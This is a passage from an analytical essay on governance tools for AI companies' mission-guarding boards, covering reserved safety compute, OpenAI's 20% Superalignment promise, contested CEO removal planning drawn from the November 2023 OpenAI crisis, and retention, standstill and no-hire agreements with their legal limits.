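A company can much more easily reserve a small share of its computing power for the board. The SSC could use it to rerun safety tests without asking management for machine time. Paragraph 13 covers "resources" generally, though it does not name computing power. A fixed number of chips would be worth requesting before a release is disputed, because managers are likely to say during a dispute that none are free.

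### What happened to the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, called Superalignment, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team was to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Although it belonged to the company and not to the nonprofit's board, this is the best-known attempt to reserve computing power for safety at an AI company.

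The team never got anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). It competed for chips in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Four people told *The New Yorker* (also quoted by thezvi) that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Members of the team believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

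Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The last reading matches what *The New Yorker*'s sources reported, although they may have measured the share against a different total. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before its first year was up.

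Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati. She told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike later described the promise, which researchers had no way to enforce, as "a pretty effective retention tool".

Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse after the board's defeat in November 2023. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its share, stopped working at the company then. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, the team's computing power depended on its standing with executives. A stronger promise would specify a number of chip-hours each month, on hardware as good as the company uses for its leading models, and give someone outside management the right to enforce it. The Foundation could hold that right under the Support and Services Agreement.

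### Why a board might want assets it can't use

The usual objection to these designs is that a mission-guarding board could do little with the assets it held. Weights lose much of their value within months. OpenAI, for example, planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with a new model the next month. An old model would not keep customers for long, and the Foundation has neither the engineers to improve it nor the computers to serve it to millions of people.

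Storing a second copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. If each of two sites had an independent 2% chance of theft per year, the annual chance of a theft from at least one would be about 4%. An escrow agent would probably have weaker defences than a leading AI company. Encryption helps, especially if the board keeps the key and the agent holds only the encrypted file, but then someone has to protect the key.

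However, the board may only need to deny the assets to others, not run a rival laboratory. For that purpose, it matters much less that old weights lose value, because the board would be withholding the newest ones. The Foundation's lack of engineers would not matter much either. Requiring a second approval from the board also avoids the extra copy, since the weights stay where they are and the board holds only part of what unlocks them.

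The bargaining in November 2023 might have changed if OpenAI's nonprofit had been able to end Microsoft's licence and lock the model weights that weekend. Microsoft could still have hired 747 people, but they would have arrived without GPT-4, and Microsoft would have lost the model behind several of its own products. The staff knew how to train another model and Microsoft had the chips, so they might have caught up within a year or so. But the prospect of a year's delay, rather than a restart on Monday, would have given Microsoft a strong reason to negotiate with the directors. Letting the company collapse would also have paused the work rather than just moved it.

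The directors might not have dared to cut off the model, because doing so would have hurt customers who had no part in the dispute and given staff one more reason to leave. A power to freeze new releases and transfers while existing products kept running would have been easier to use, and it would still have made the move to Microsoft less attractive.

Investors are the greater obstacle. In December 2024, OpenAI said in a passage quoted by ProMarket that at the scale of capital it required, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". This was hardly neutral evidence, since OpenAI was arguing for its own restructuring, and Microsoft had invested billions while the AGI clause was in force. But that clause concerned a technology that did not yet exist, and Microsoft got rid of it as the prospect came closer. A partner that builds its products on today's model would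 ask for much more protection against losing it, and will usually get that protection if it is also paying for the computers.

The OpenAI Foundation can't take back what Microsoft already has until at least 2032 unless Microsoft agrees. It has more freedom with partners that have not yet signed. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been able to offer all its products through other cloud companies, which could put its weights in more data centres. The Foundation could ask that each new contract require the provider to stop running a model when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) orders it. This term would be far easier to get before the provider has built a business on the model.

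## Planning in advance to remove and replace a chief executive

A lock on the model weights might have given OpenAI's directors more time in November 2023, but they would still have needed someone to run the company. Neither of the interim chief executives they appointed that week defended the dismissal to the staff. Most large companies have plans for replacing their chief executive, but these usually assume that nobody will oppose the change.

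### What ordinary succession planning covers

An ordinary succession plan has two parts. For an emergency, such as a sudden death, the board keeps the name of someone who can take over the same day, a list of people to call, and a draft announcement. For a retirement, the board writes down what the next chief executive should be good at, gives a few internal candidates bigger jobs to test them, and compares them with outsiders. The current chief executive normally helps prepare both parts.

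Stock exchange and securities rules require fairly little succession planning. Section 303A.09 of the New York Stock Exchange's manual requires listed companies to publish guidelines that cover succession, including "in the event of an emergency or the retirement of the CEO". Nasdaq has no equivalent rule. In 2009 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in Staff Legal Bulletin 14E, called succession planning a key function of the board. The bulletin did not require any company to have a plan, but it meant that companies could generally no longer exclude shareholder proposals on the subject as ordinary business.

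Many boards had done little to plan for replacing their chief executive. In 2010 the search firm Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance surveyed about 140 chief executives and directors of North American companies. More than half could not immediately name a successor if they needed one, and 39% had no viable internal candidate. Boards spent an average of two hours a year on succession planning. The survey is old, but even boards that now spend two or three times as long could still have only a rough plan.

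### Why a plan for death or retirement does not fit a dismissal

Staff who would want an emergency succession plan to work after a chief executive's death may want it to fail after a contested dismissal. The emergency successor is usually a deputy whom the chief executive promoted, and the chief executive has often helped to write the plan and knows whom the directors will call. A dismissal, unlike a retirement, can also lead a business partner to offer jobs to the entire workforce.

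Boards get very little practice at dismissing chief executives. Lucian Taylor, in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), found that large American companies dismiss only about 2% of their chief executives a year. His model can explain a rate this low only if boards behave as though a dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributes most of that amount to directors' reluctance to act and little to a real loss.

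When boards do remove a chief executive, it is usually after bad results. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) covers 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. A fall in an industry's performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the chance that a company in it would force out its chief executive, even though no single executive controls an industry. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, dismissed a chief executive whose company was growing very fast. A mission-guarding board will often be in that position, because the decisions that endanger its mission may also make investors rich.

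The value of planning is harder to measure. *The $112 Billion CEO Succession Problem* (Favaro, Karlsson and Neilson, 2015) estimates that, among the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, those that forced out their chief executives would together have been worth $112 billion more each year if the changes had been planned. But companies that dismiss a chief executive are usually already in trouble, which probably explains much of the difference.

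### How Mira Murati became interim chief and came to oppose the board

OpenAI's directors promoted a senior deputy, which is roughly what an ordinary emergency plan would have called for. Murati looked like a good choice because she was chief technology officer and had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her testimony that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had also put her criticisms to Altman directly, in a document dated September 2022.

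However, Murati had not agreed to defend the dismissal. According to Toner's testimony, which Field reported, Murati told the directors that she did not want the job unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati could do much of that herself by telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the decision, but found her "totally uninterested" in doing so. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own stance would determine the outcome.

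Murati's account is less favorable to the board. She testified that her concerns were entirely about management, and that she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. Robertson and colleagues noted her statement that after the dismissal OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." An executive can have serious complaints about her boss without wanting him dismissed, let alone wanting his job. The directors seem to have signed the document appointing her before finding out what she wanted.

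*OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that by Sunday, Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. She refused to sign a statement in which the board stood by its decision. She kept Altman informed by text about the directors' discussions, including their plan to install a new chief executive that night. She described the new chief as "rando twitch guy" and told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

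So the board's appointee was using her position to reverse the decision that had put her in it. She may well have believed that this was the only way to save the company. But the directors had apparently given her a chief executive's full powers, including the power to hire, without first settling whether she would use them on their behalf.

### Emmett Shear's conditions and the approach to Anthropic

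Shear had even less time to prepare. He wrote in a post, reprinted in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), that he had been called about the job that day and accepted after a few hours' thought. He had left Twitch earlier that year and had been avoiding full-time work.

Emmett Shear questioned the directors before becoming OpenAI's interim chief executive, and they told him that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He wrote that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". He planned to spend 30 days hiring an independent investigator to report on everything that had led up to the dismissal, talking to employees, partners, investors and customers, and rebuilding the management team. If the results called for it, he would press for major changes in governance. He also said publicly that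 the board had handled the removal "very badly".

The plan was sensible, but it came two days late. According to a news account, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. This is not sworn testimony, but it fits the post, which put an investigation first. If this is true, the directors had hired a chief executive who had not seen their case against Altman. Shear welcomed Altman's return, writing that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

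Between these two appointments, the directors considered a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal that weekend, but he did not know which side had approached the other. Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic joined a call with the board, where they expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what these were, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive.

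Toner confirmed in her deposition that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Robertson and colleagues quote her as calling this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Amodei had worked at OpenAI and understood the technology far better than Shear did. But he had left to found a competitor whose investors included Google and Amazon, Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. Microsoft objected to two potential directors that week because of their ties to competitors, so it was unlikely to welcome a chief executive with closer ties.

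The directors were considering all this a day or two after they dismissed Altman, although at least one of them had had plenty of time to think about a replacement. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. That mistake probably explains the lack of a plan better than haste does, because directors who expected a calm response had little reason to prepare for a revolt.

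### Market Basket and Uber

Market Basket, a family-owned chain of 71 supermarkets in New England, dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in June 2014. His cousin led the side of the family that controlled the board. The directors had two outsiders ready to share the job, but drivers and warehouse workers stopped delivering fresh food in mid-July. *We Are Market Basket* (Korschun and Welker, 2015) describes how the company then dismissed eight organisers, customers shopped elsewhere in support of the staff, and the shelves emptied. In late August the cousin's side agreed to sell its 50.5% of the company to Demoulas for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned to his job.

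Market Basket's directors held out for about two months, far longer than OpenAI's did. They had successors who wanted the job and the support of the owners of half the company, and none of the chain's 25,000 employees had a standing job offer from a company like Microsoft. The directors still lost, because the workers who moved the food did not accept the new leaders.

In 2017, investors rather than the board forced Travis Kalanick to resign as Uber's chief executive, and he was not reinstated. That February, a former engineer, Susan Fowler, had published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber hired a law firm to investigate its culture, and the board adopted the firm's recommendations in June. Kalanick began a leave of absence on the day they became public. A week later, five large investors demanded his resignation and he resigned, as Isaac recounts in *Super Pumped* (2019).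 More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but they were less than a tenth of the workforce. A committee of executives ran Uber for about ten weeks, until Dara Khosrowshahi took over.

By then an outside law firm had investigated Uber's problems, and the staff had been reading about them for months. No competitor had offered to hire all the staff, and many of them owned shares that seemed likely to be worth more without Kalanick. A mission-guarding board can commission a similar investigation, but it usually can't count on investors to demand what it wants.

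Market Basket's board removed Demoulas again in 2025, but more slowly than before. It put him on paid leave in May while a law firm investigated, then dismissed him in September. The directors complained, among other things, that he would not work with them on a succession plan. Some loyal managers protested, but the stores stayed open. The leave may have helped by giving employees time to get used to running the company without him. But his three sisters, who together held most of the shares, also backed the board this time, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

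### Preparing before the board acts

A plan for a contested removal would begin with directors agreeing in writing, while nobody is in trouble, on the kinds of conduct that would justify it. They would then keep a dated record of any such incident, with the documents attached and the name of the director who checked them. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes McCauley's deposition on six incidents behind Altman's dismissal. Four concerned the GPT-4 approvals, the India test, the launch of ChatGPT and the review of GPT-4 Turbo. In the other two, by McCauley's account, Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board and falsely reported that she had said Toner should leave it.

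Several of these were many months old by November 2023. With a running record, the directors would not have had to rely on Sutskever's secondhand memo. Sutskever had suggested colleagues they could question, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. According to Robertson and colleagues, the board did not look at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files or let either man give his side.

A board could reasonably remove a chief executive for releasing a model without a safety review or failing to give directors reliable information. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk on how nonprofits are supposed to work and said that, in his opinion, a board cannot accept a chief executive who does either (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering questions about assumed facts, but few specialists in nonprofit law would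 disagree with the principle.

The main risk in gathering evidence is a leak. If each person the directors question has an independent 5% chance of telling the chief executive, the chance of a leak is about 19% with four people and about 40% with ten. Directors can reduce this risk by keeping a record as part of ordinary oversight, so that they need few interviews at the end.

The plan also needs a successor who has heard the reasons, agreed in writing to serve, and promised to tell the staff that the decision was right. Murati had done only the first of these, and Shear may not have heard the reasons in any detail. The successor should not be the main witness, as Murati was, because staff may suspect the successor's motives, and if the successor changes sides, the board loses its new leader and its best evidence at once. Market Basket's experience in 2014 suggests choosing someone the staff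 already respect, with a second person in reserve.

The board's chair could serve as interim chief executive. Ballinger and Marcel (2010), in *The Use of an Interim CEO during Succession Episodes and Firm Performance*, found that companies performed worse under an interim chief and were more likely to fail later, especially if the interim chief was not also the chair. OpenAI's directors could not use this option in 2023 because they removed their chair, Brockman, from the board along with Altman. A mission-guarding board could keep the option open by choosing a chair who could run the company for a month or two.

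The riskiest conversation in the plan is probably the one with a possible successor, who may go straight to the chief executive. Ordinary succession planning lets directors do some of the groundwork without raising suspicion. They can meet senior executives every year, with the chief executive's knowledge, and ask how they would handle an emergency. Directors only need secrecy when they ask whether an executive would serve against the chief executive's wishes, and they can wait to ask that until a day or two before the removal. A refusal then might expose the plan, but the directors would at least learn, while they could still stop, that they had nobody to lead the company.

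The successor should also help write the explanation. OpenAI's board gave one sentence of reasons on Friday. On Sunday it stated more fully that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but by then its interim chief would not sign the statement. The directors need a public statement, a longer account for staff, and answers to the obvious questions, all of which their lawyers have checked. A draft can leak, and any mistake in it will damage the rest of the case. But asking the successor to sign it beforehand is an easy way to find out how firm the promise is.

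### The day of the removal

As its first public step, the board could put the chief executive on paid leave during an inquiry. The directors would tell him that the leave starts immediately, that outside lawyers will hear his side, and that he must not discuss the dispute with staff. The board would be asking employees only to wait a few weeks, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's directors asked employees to accept the permanent loss of their chief executive after a one-sentence explanation. If the evidence turned out to be weak, the board could reinstate him without humiliation.

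Leave also limits what the chief executive may do. Altman was free to plan a new company from the moment of his dismissal. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup". An executive on leave still owes the company loyalty, so recruiting its staff for someone else would probably give the board a further reason to dismiss him. The risk is that he knows what is coming and has weeks to organise. He can also resign the same day, which ends most of his duties of loyalty. If staff believe that the board has already decided to dismiss him, they will treat the leave as a dismissal.

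Partners and regulators should hear from the company within the hour. In 2023 OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft or any other investor or customer beforehand, and Nadella heard the news from Murati, who soon asked for his help to reverse the decision. He later testified that when departing staff began talking about starting a new company, he wanted to ensure Microsoft could "hang onto the band". A director and a committed successor could have called early to confirm that the service and contracts would continue, and to name someone to contact.

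The directors could call the attorneys general at the same time. California's memorandum does not require advance notice of a change of chief executive, but an official who already knows the reasons is less likely to be alarmed by the staff's version. Telling a partner earlier would be more courteous, but it would give the partner time to warn the chief executive or prepare an offer to the staff. A listed company must publicly report a chief executive's departure within four business days and must be careful about telling large shareholders first.

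Someone loyal to the board also has to control the company's systems, including payroll, staff-wide email, cloud accounts and access to model weights. Records need protection too, since Sutskever had feared that Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear". The plan should also limit the interim chief's powers. If Murati had needed the board's consent to hire executives, she could not have planned to rehire Altman on her own authority. Altman was back inside OpenAI's offices on Sunday and posted a photograph of himself holding a guest badge, Axios reported.

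These controls carry risks. The board has to tell a few technical staff about its secret plan, and a mistake in changing access could interrupt service to customers. Conspicuous security would also make it easier for the chief executive's allies to call the removal a coup.

### A fixed period for the decision

In 2023 the directors were negotiating Altman's return almost as soon as they had dismissed him. He complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", while she was telling him that they were convinced he had to go. Employees and investors could reasonably conclude that a little more pressure would get him reinstated.

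Before removing a chief executive, a board could resolve that for 30 days it will not reinstate them, make the removal final or resign. Investigators would report by the end of that period, and the directors would then vote. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, also chose 30 days, but nearly all the staff had signed a letter against the board within a day of his appointment.

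A majority of directors can repeal their own resolution, so this one would do little to bind them unless they had also made a promise to someone else. They could write the 30-day period into the successor's contract or give the attorneys general an undertaking. But the company may not last 30 days. Microsoft was ready to register its subsidiary on the first working day after the dismissal, and a board that kept its promise not to negotiate might have lost all its staff. How long the board can wait depends largely on what staff and partners agreed to before the crisis.

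Such a plan probably would not have changed the outcome if 747 employees had still signed, though it would have given the directors a chief executive prepared to stay, a better case and a few more days. It might have helped more by reducing the number of signatures. If a respected executive had told staff that Friday that she had raised these concerns herself and was willing to lead the company, some of them might have waited to hear more, though nobody can know how many.

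### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have published a succession plan. Not For Private Gain noted that the restructuring agreements require the business to have a nominating and governance committee of independent directors. Such a committee handles succession at many companies, but whether OpenAI's does is not public. A listing on the New York Stock Exchange would require the company to publish at least a general policy on succession.

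*Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Altman told *Forbes* he ultimately wants to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI system. That hope for the company's future would not help directors replace him if they lost confidence in him next month.

Brockman may now be the most likely human successor to Altman in an emergency. He took over the ChatGPT product business in July 2026 when Fidji Simo left, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). He helped found the company and knows it well, so he would be a natural choice if Altman fell ill. But he resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, which would make him a poor choice in a contested removal. OpenAI's board therefore probably needs a different successor for each kind of vacancy.

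One candidate for the second could be the Foundation's chief executive, a post still empty in September. Not For Private Gain has asked for someone independent with expertise in overseeing the business as well as in grantmaking. That person could get to know the company's senior staff through the job. But a Foundation chief who stood to take over the business would have a personal interest in finding fault with Altman, so the board might have to rule out making that appointment permanent.

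A removal would also take more votes than in 2023, when four directors were enough. The business's board has nine members including Altman, so five of the other eight would have to agree, and each director the organisers approach could leak the plan. Dismissing Altman as chief executive would not remove him from the two boards, which would take separate decisions.

### What the founders' votes mean for removing Anthropic's chief executive

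Anthropic does not seem to have published a plan for a contested removal either, and Nasdaq, where it has applied to list, will not require one. As a "controlled company", Anthropic will also be exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirements that independent directors make up a majority of the board and oversee nominations. Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. Either post would make her an obvious emergency replacement for Dario Amodei, but she is his sister, so the board could hardly rely on her to lead the company if it had removed him against his will.

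The founders' special share does not let them veto Amodei's dismissal, because the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. With seven seats, four trust-elected directors could outvote the other three, but if one of the four voted against the motion, it would fail by four votes to three. Under Delaware's default rule, a board of seven needs four directors present to hold a vote, so if one of the four was missing, the other three could stop the meeting by staying away. The trustees would therefore have to keep all four seats filled and be sure of all four directors before anyone spoke to Amodei.

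The founders would still have considerable power if Amodei were dismissed. Their 50.1% of the general vote would let them keep him on the board as one of the three directors the trust does not choose, much as Kalanick stayed on Uber's board. If he also left their holding company, the six remaining founders would be enough to keep the special share in force.

If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, they could try to change it, replace its directors and bring Amodei back. Delaware law generally requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, unless the charter lets shareholders act in writing without a meeting. In those ten days, the new chief executive would have to win over enough employees to defeat the vote, and the four directors would have to refuse any demand to resign before it.

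## Agreements with staff and business partners made before a crisis

Better evidence, more secure board seats and a committed successor would all have strengthened OpenAI's directors in November 2023, but none would have stopped engineers from moving straight to Microsoft for the same pay. Helen Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer to hire staff "changed the calculus" for the directors (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). It "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which gave Altman more power to demand his job back.

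The directors could do little about this over a weekend, but earlier contracts might have made a revolt less attractive to staff, or harder for a partner to support. Such contracts are meant to change behavior, so the test is how many of the 747 would still have signed and whether Microsoft would still have prepared its subsidiary.

### The employee share sale

When the directors dismissed Altman, many employees were a few weeks away from selling shares. Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares at a set price until a deadline. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) cited a report that the sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might close the next month. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, estimated that key employees' holdings would be worth more than $10 million. In April,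 investors had valued the company at about $28 billion, according to HRKatha. An employee who lost this sale and later sold at the April price would have received about two-thirds less.

Staff had good reason to think that the sale depended on Altman. Thrive was proceeding on the assumption that it could bring him back and had not yet sent any money, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Private trading in OpenAI shares had dried up on the Friday Altman was dismissed. Some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. Fortune (2023) called the employee sale "as good as dead" without Altman. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on after his return, and staff got an extra month to decide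 whether to sell.

Even an employee with no opinion of Altman had a financial reason to sign the letter, though this does not prove that staff signed for the money. Several current and former employees later said that moving to Microsoft had been a bluff to get Altman reinstated, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Employees Did Not Want to Work for Microsoft*, which relayed a Business Insider report. They expected to lose pay, equity and the share sale if they moved. If they were typical, the directors gave in to a threat that many signatories did not want to carry out.

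### Pay that does not depend on who is in charge

A company could require the investors in a share sale to complete it even if the chief executive leaves. In return, they would probably ask for a lower price or the right to withdraw if revenue collapsed. A mission-guarding board could also guarantee a minimum price itself. Suppose employees plan to sell $1 billion of shares, and the board's foundation promises to buy them at 70% of the agreed price if the investors withdraw after the board dismisses the chief executive. Staff could then lose at most $300 million, but the foundation would need $700 million in cash in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit could hardly have raised that much in 2023, but the OpenAI Foundation could now if it sold some of its own shares beforehand.

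Retention pay gives employees a reason to stay, whereas a guaranteed sale only removes a reason to revolt. The company promises each employee a sum on a fixed date if they still work there, whoever is chief executive by then. The company has to make the promise before the dispute, because a bonus announced the day after a dismissal looks like a bribe.

In California, employment contracts signed since 1 January 2026 generally can't require workers to repay money because they leave, as Mayer Brown's *A Deeper Dive Into California’s New Limitations on “Stay or Pay” Clauses* (2026) explains. The law makes an exception for some signing bonuses, but it does not expressly exempt a retention bonus paid partway through a job. A company that breaks the law owes each affected worker at least $5,000. Paying the bonus at the end of the retention period is safer, because an employee who leaves early then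 loses only money they had not yet earned, which the law arguably allows.

These arrangements could also make a board careless. Employees who might lose their savings will question a board's decision closely. If the board has insured them against that loss, it has less reason to explain itself.

A stock market listing would make some of this unnecessary, since employees could sell to anyone and no single group of investors could call off the sale. But employees usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell. A dismissal during that period would leave them much like OpenAI's staff in 2023, exposed to a fall in the value of shares they could not yet sell.

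### Questions and votes

OpenAI's staff had little reason to trust directors whom most of them had probably never met. Independent directors could meet staff every quarter, without executives in the room, and answer questions. Staff could also elect a small panel whose members sign confidentiality agreements. On the day of a dismissal, the directors would show the panel their evidence, and the panel would tell colleagues whether it found the reasons serious. The board could then persuade staff without publishing documents that its lawyers wanted to keep private. If the panel found the reasons weak, the directors would probably lose their seats.

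Staff could also use a secret ballot. The 2023 letter carried names, and Wccftech mentions employees who felt pressure to sign. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* pointed out that if Altman returned, the few who hadn't signed would in effect be publicly listed as disliking the boss. A ballot run by an outside firm might have shown much less support for leaving than 97%, or it might equally have confirmed the figure, in which case the directors could no longer have hoped that staff were bluffing.

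Binding staff votes are riskier. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, breaks ties. A staff vote on directors could defeat the purpose of a mission-guarding board. With such a vote, OpenAI's employees would have legally removed every director by that Monday evening. The LessWrong commenter similarly argued that the board existed to keep employees' financial interests from controlling the company. Anthropic's Class E shares may already give employees some power of this kind over its trustees.

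A narrower vote would be safer. The company could be required to get employees' consent before weakening its safety committee or changing its mission, but employees would have no say over who leads it. Even if they voted for a change because it would raise the value of their shares, the board could still reject it. Someone would have to decide which changes count as weakening the committee, and staff might block a useful reform by mistake.

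### What a partner could promise

No prominent proposal for AI companies seems to include a guaranteed supply of computing power during a leadership dispute, a pause in renegotiation, or a temporary bar on bulk hiring. The closest examples come from other industries.

Under a supply guarantee, a cloud company would keep providing the agreed computing power at the agreed price for, say, 180 days after any change of chief executive, as long as the customer paid its bills. In 2014, 18 large banks signed a similar protocol, agreeing to wait, usually for a day or two, before ending certain contracts with a bank that regulators were rescuing. American bankruptcy law also stops many suppliers from cancelling a contract just because the customer has gone bankrupt.

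Microsoft did not cut off OpenAI's computing power in 2023. But if Microsoft had guaranteed it beforehand, the directors could have told staff and customers that the computers would keep running. They would not have had to check first with Microsoft, which was then preparing to hire those staff.

A standstill agreement would limit a business partner's bargaining during a crisis. In takeovers, a bidder that receives confidential information often promises not to buy more shares or seek board seats for a period. An AI company's partner could promise not to reopen its contract, demand changes to the board or withhold routine approvals for 90 days after the board dismisses the chief executive. Such a promise would have barred Microsoft from demanding changes to OpenAI's board in 2023. People familiar with Microsoft's thinking told the South China Morning Post that the company would accept Altman's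 return to OpenAI if the directors resigned and the governance changed. Microsoft was also considering asking for a larger role on the board.

This is probably the easiest of the three promises to get, since a partner gives up almost nothing in normal times and it doesn't restrict anyone's job. However, it would be hard to enforce against private messages, such as Microsoft's texts to Altman about possible directors.

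OpenAI has reduced its dependence on one supplier, though for commercial reasons. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI use rival clouds when Microsoft did not want the business, according to Clark (2025). GeekWire reported that Amazon moved quickly to offer OpenAI's models once the 2026 renegotiation allowed it. No single company could now easily switch off everything OpenAI runs. But each new supplier is also a large technology company, with the chips and money to take in a departing team, so a board would need the supply guarantee and the standstill from each of them.

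A ban on bulk hiring would have affected the events of 2023 most directly. The partner would agree to hire none of the company's staff, or only a handful, for 90 days after a dismissal. Under such a ban, Microsoft could not have hired everyone at OpenAI into a new subsidiary.

Microsoft would have had a serious objection to a hiring bar. Nadella testified that he made the offer partly because "the worst outcome" would have been for staff to leave for Microsoft's competitors, as GeekWire reported. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's company, xAI, or starting a company of their own, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A bar that bound only Microsoft would have made these outcomes more likely. Any partner would therefore want the bar to lapse as soon as a competitor started hiring, which in 2023 happened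 after about one working day.

### Legal limits

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids nearly all promises by staff not to join a partner, which would otherwise be the most obvious way to keep them from doing so. Section 16600.5 makes these promises unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. This affects OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

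A promise between two companies is slightly more likely to hold up in court. Section 16600 applies even when a contract restrains someone who is not a party to it, so an engineer could argue that a no-hire clause between OpenAI and Microsoft was void. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeal court refused to enforce a consulting firm's no-hire clause against a client. The clause covered all the firm's employees, including the one the client hired, who had never worked on the client's project. The court did not decide whether a narrower clause would be enforceable.

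Federal antitrust law poses a much greater danger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), companies that compete for workers can commit a crime by agreeing not to hire each other's staff, even if they are also partners. An agreement that only partly restricts hiring can also be a crime, so letting Microsoft hire a handful of people would not solve the problem. Apple, Google and two other technology companies agreed to pay $415 million to settle a class action over promises not to recruit one another's employees.

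The guidelines describe an exception for a restriction that is part of a broader collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued that this exception applied to them. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft had the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees, which would have been 77 people when OpenAI had 770 staff. Those people could easily have learned which of their colleagues were worth hiring, so a promise not to recruit the engineers they worked with looks necessary to that arrangement. A 90-day bar covering all staff, meant to help directors win a dispute, would be much harder to justify.

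Regulators remain interested in such clauses. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Adamas, a building services company. The FTC said the company's contracts kept customers from hiring its cleaners and guards "without a significant penalty". The order became final in February 2026, Ogletree Deakins reported. The case suggests that a board could not avoid the problem by letting a partner hire staff for a large fee. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has shown some willingness to weigh business reasons. He opposed an earlier complaint because it alleged no facts showing that the clauses did more harm than good, according to Vedder Price's *Pair of FTC Actions Underscores Continued Focus on Labor Issues*.

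Boards also can't safely make equity depend on loyalty. In May 2024 Vox reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' equity unless they signed agreements that included a promise never to criticise the company. In two cases, the employees had seven days to sign. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that, after a public backlash, OpenAI said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, which they said illegally discouraged employees from going to regulators.

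A clause that took shares from anyone who signed a letter against the board would invite the same objections. It might also break federal labour law, which protects many joint protests by employees, and it would silence the safety researchers whose warnings a mission-guarding board most needs. Retention pay should depend only on whether people are still employed on the payment date.

### If 95% of staff threatened to leave for a partner

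Suppose a company with 1,000 employees dismisses its chief executive, and 950 of them threaten to join its main cloud supplier. One of them, an engineer, was due to sell $2 million of shares in 30 days. She thinks the sale has a 10% chance of going ahead if the dismissal stands, so it is worth $200,000 to her on average. The supplier offers her $2 million of its own shares as a replacement.

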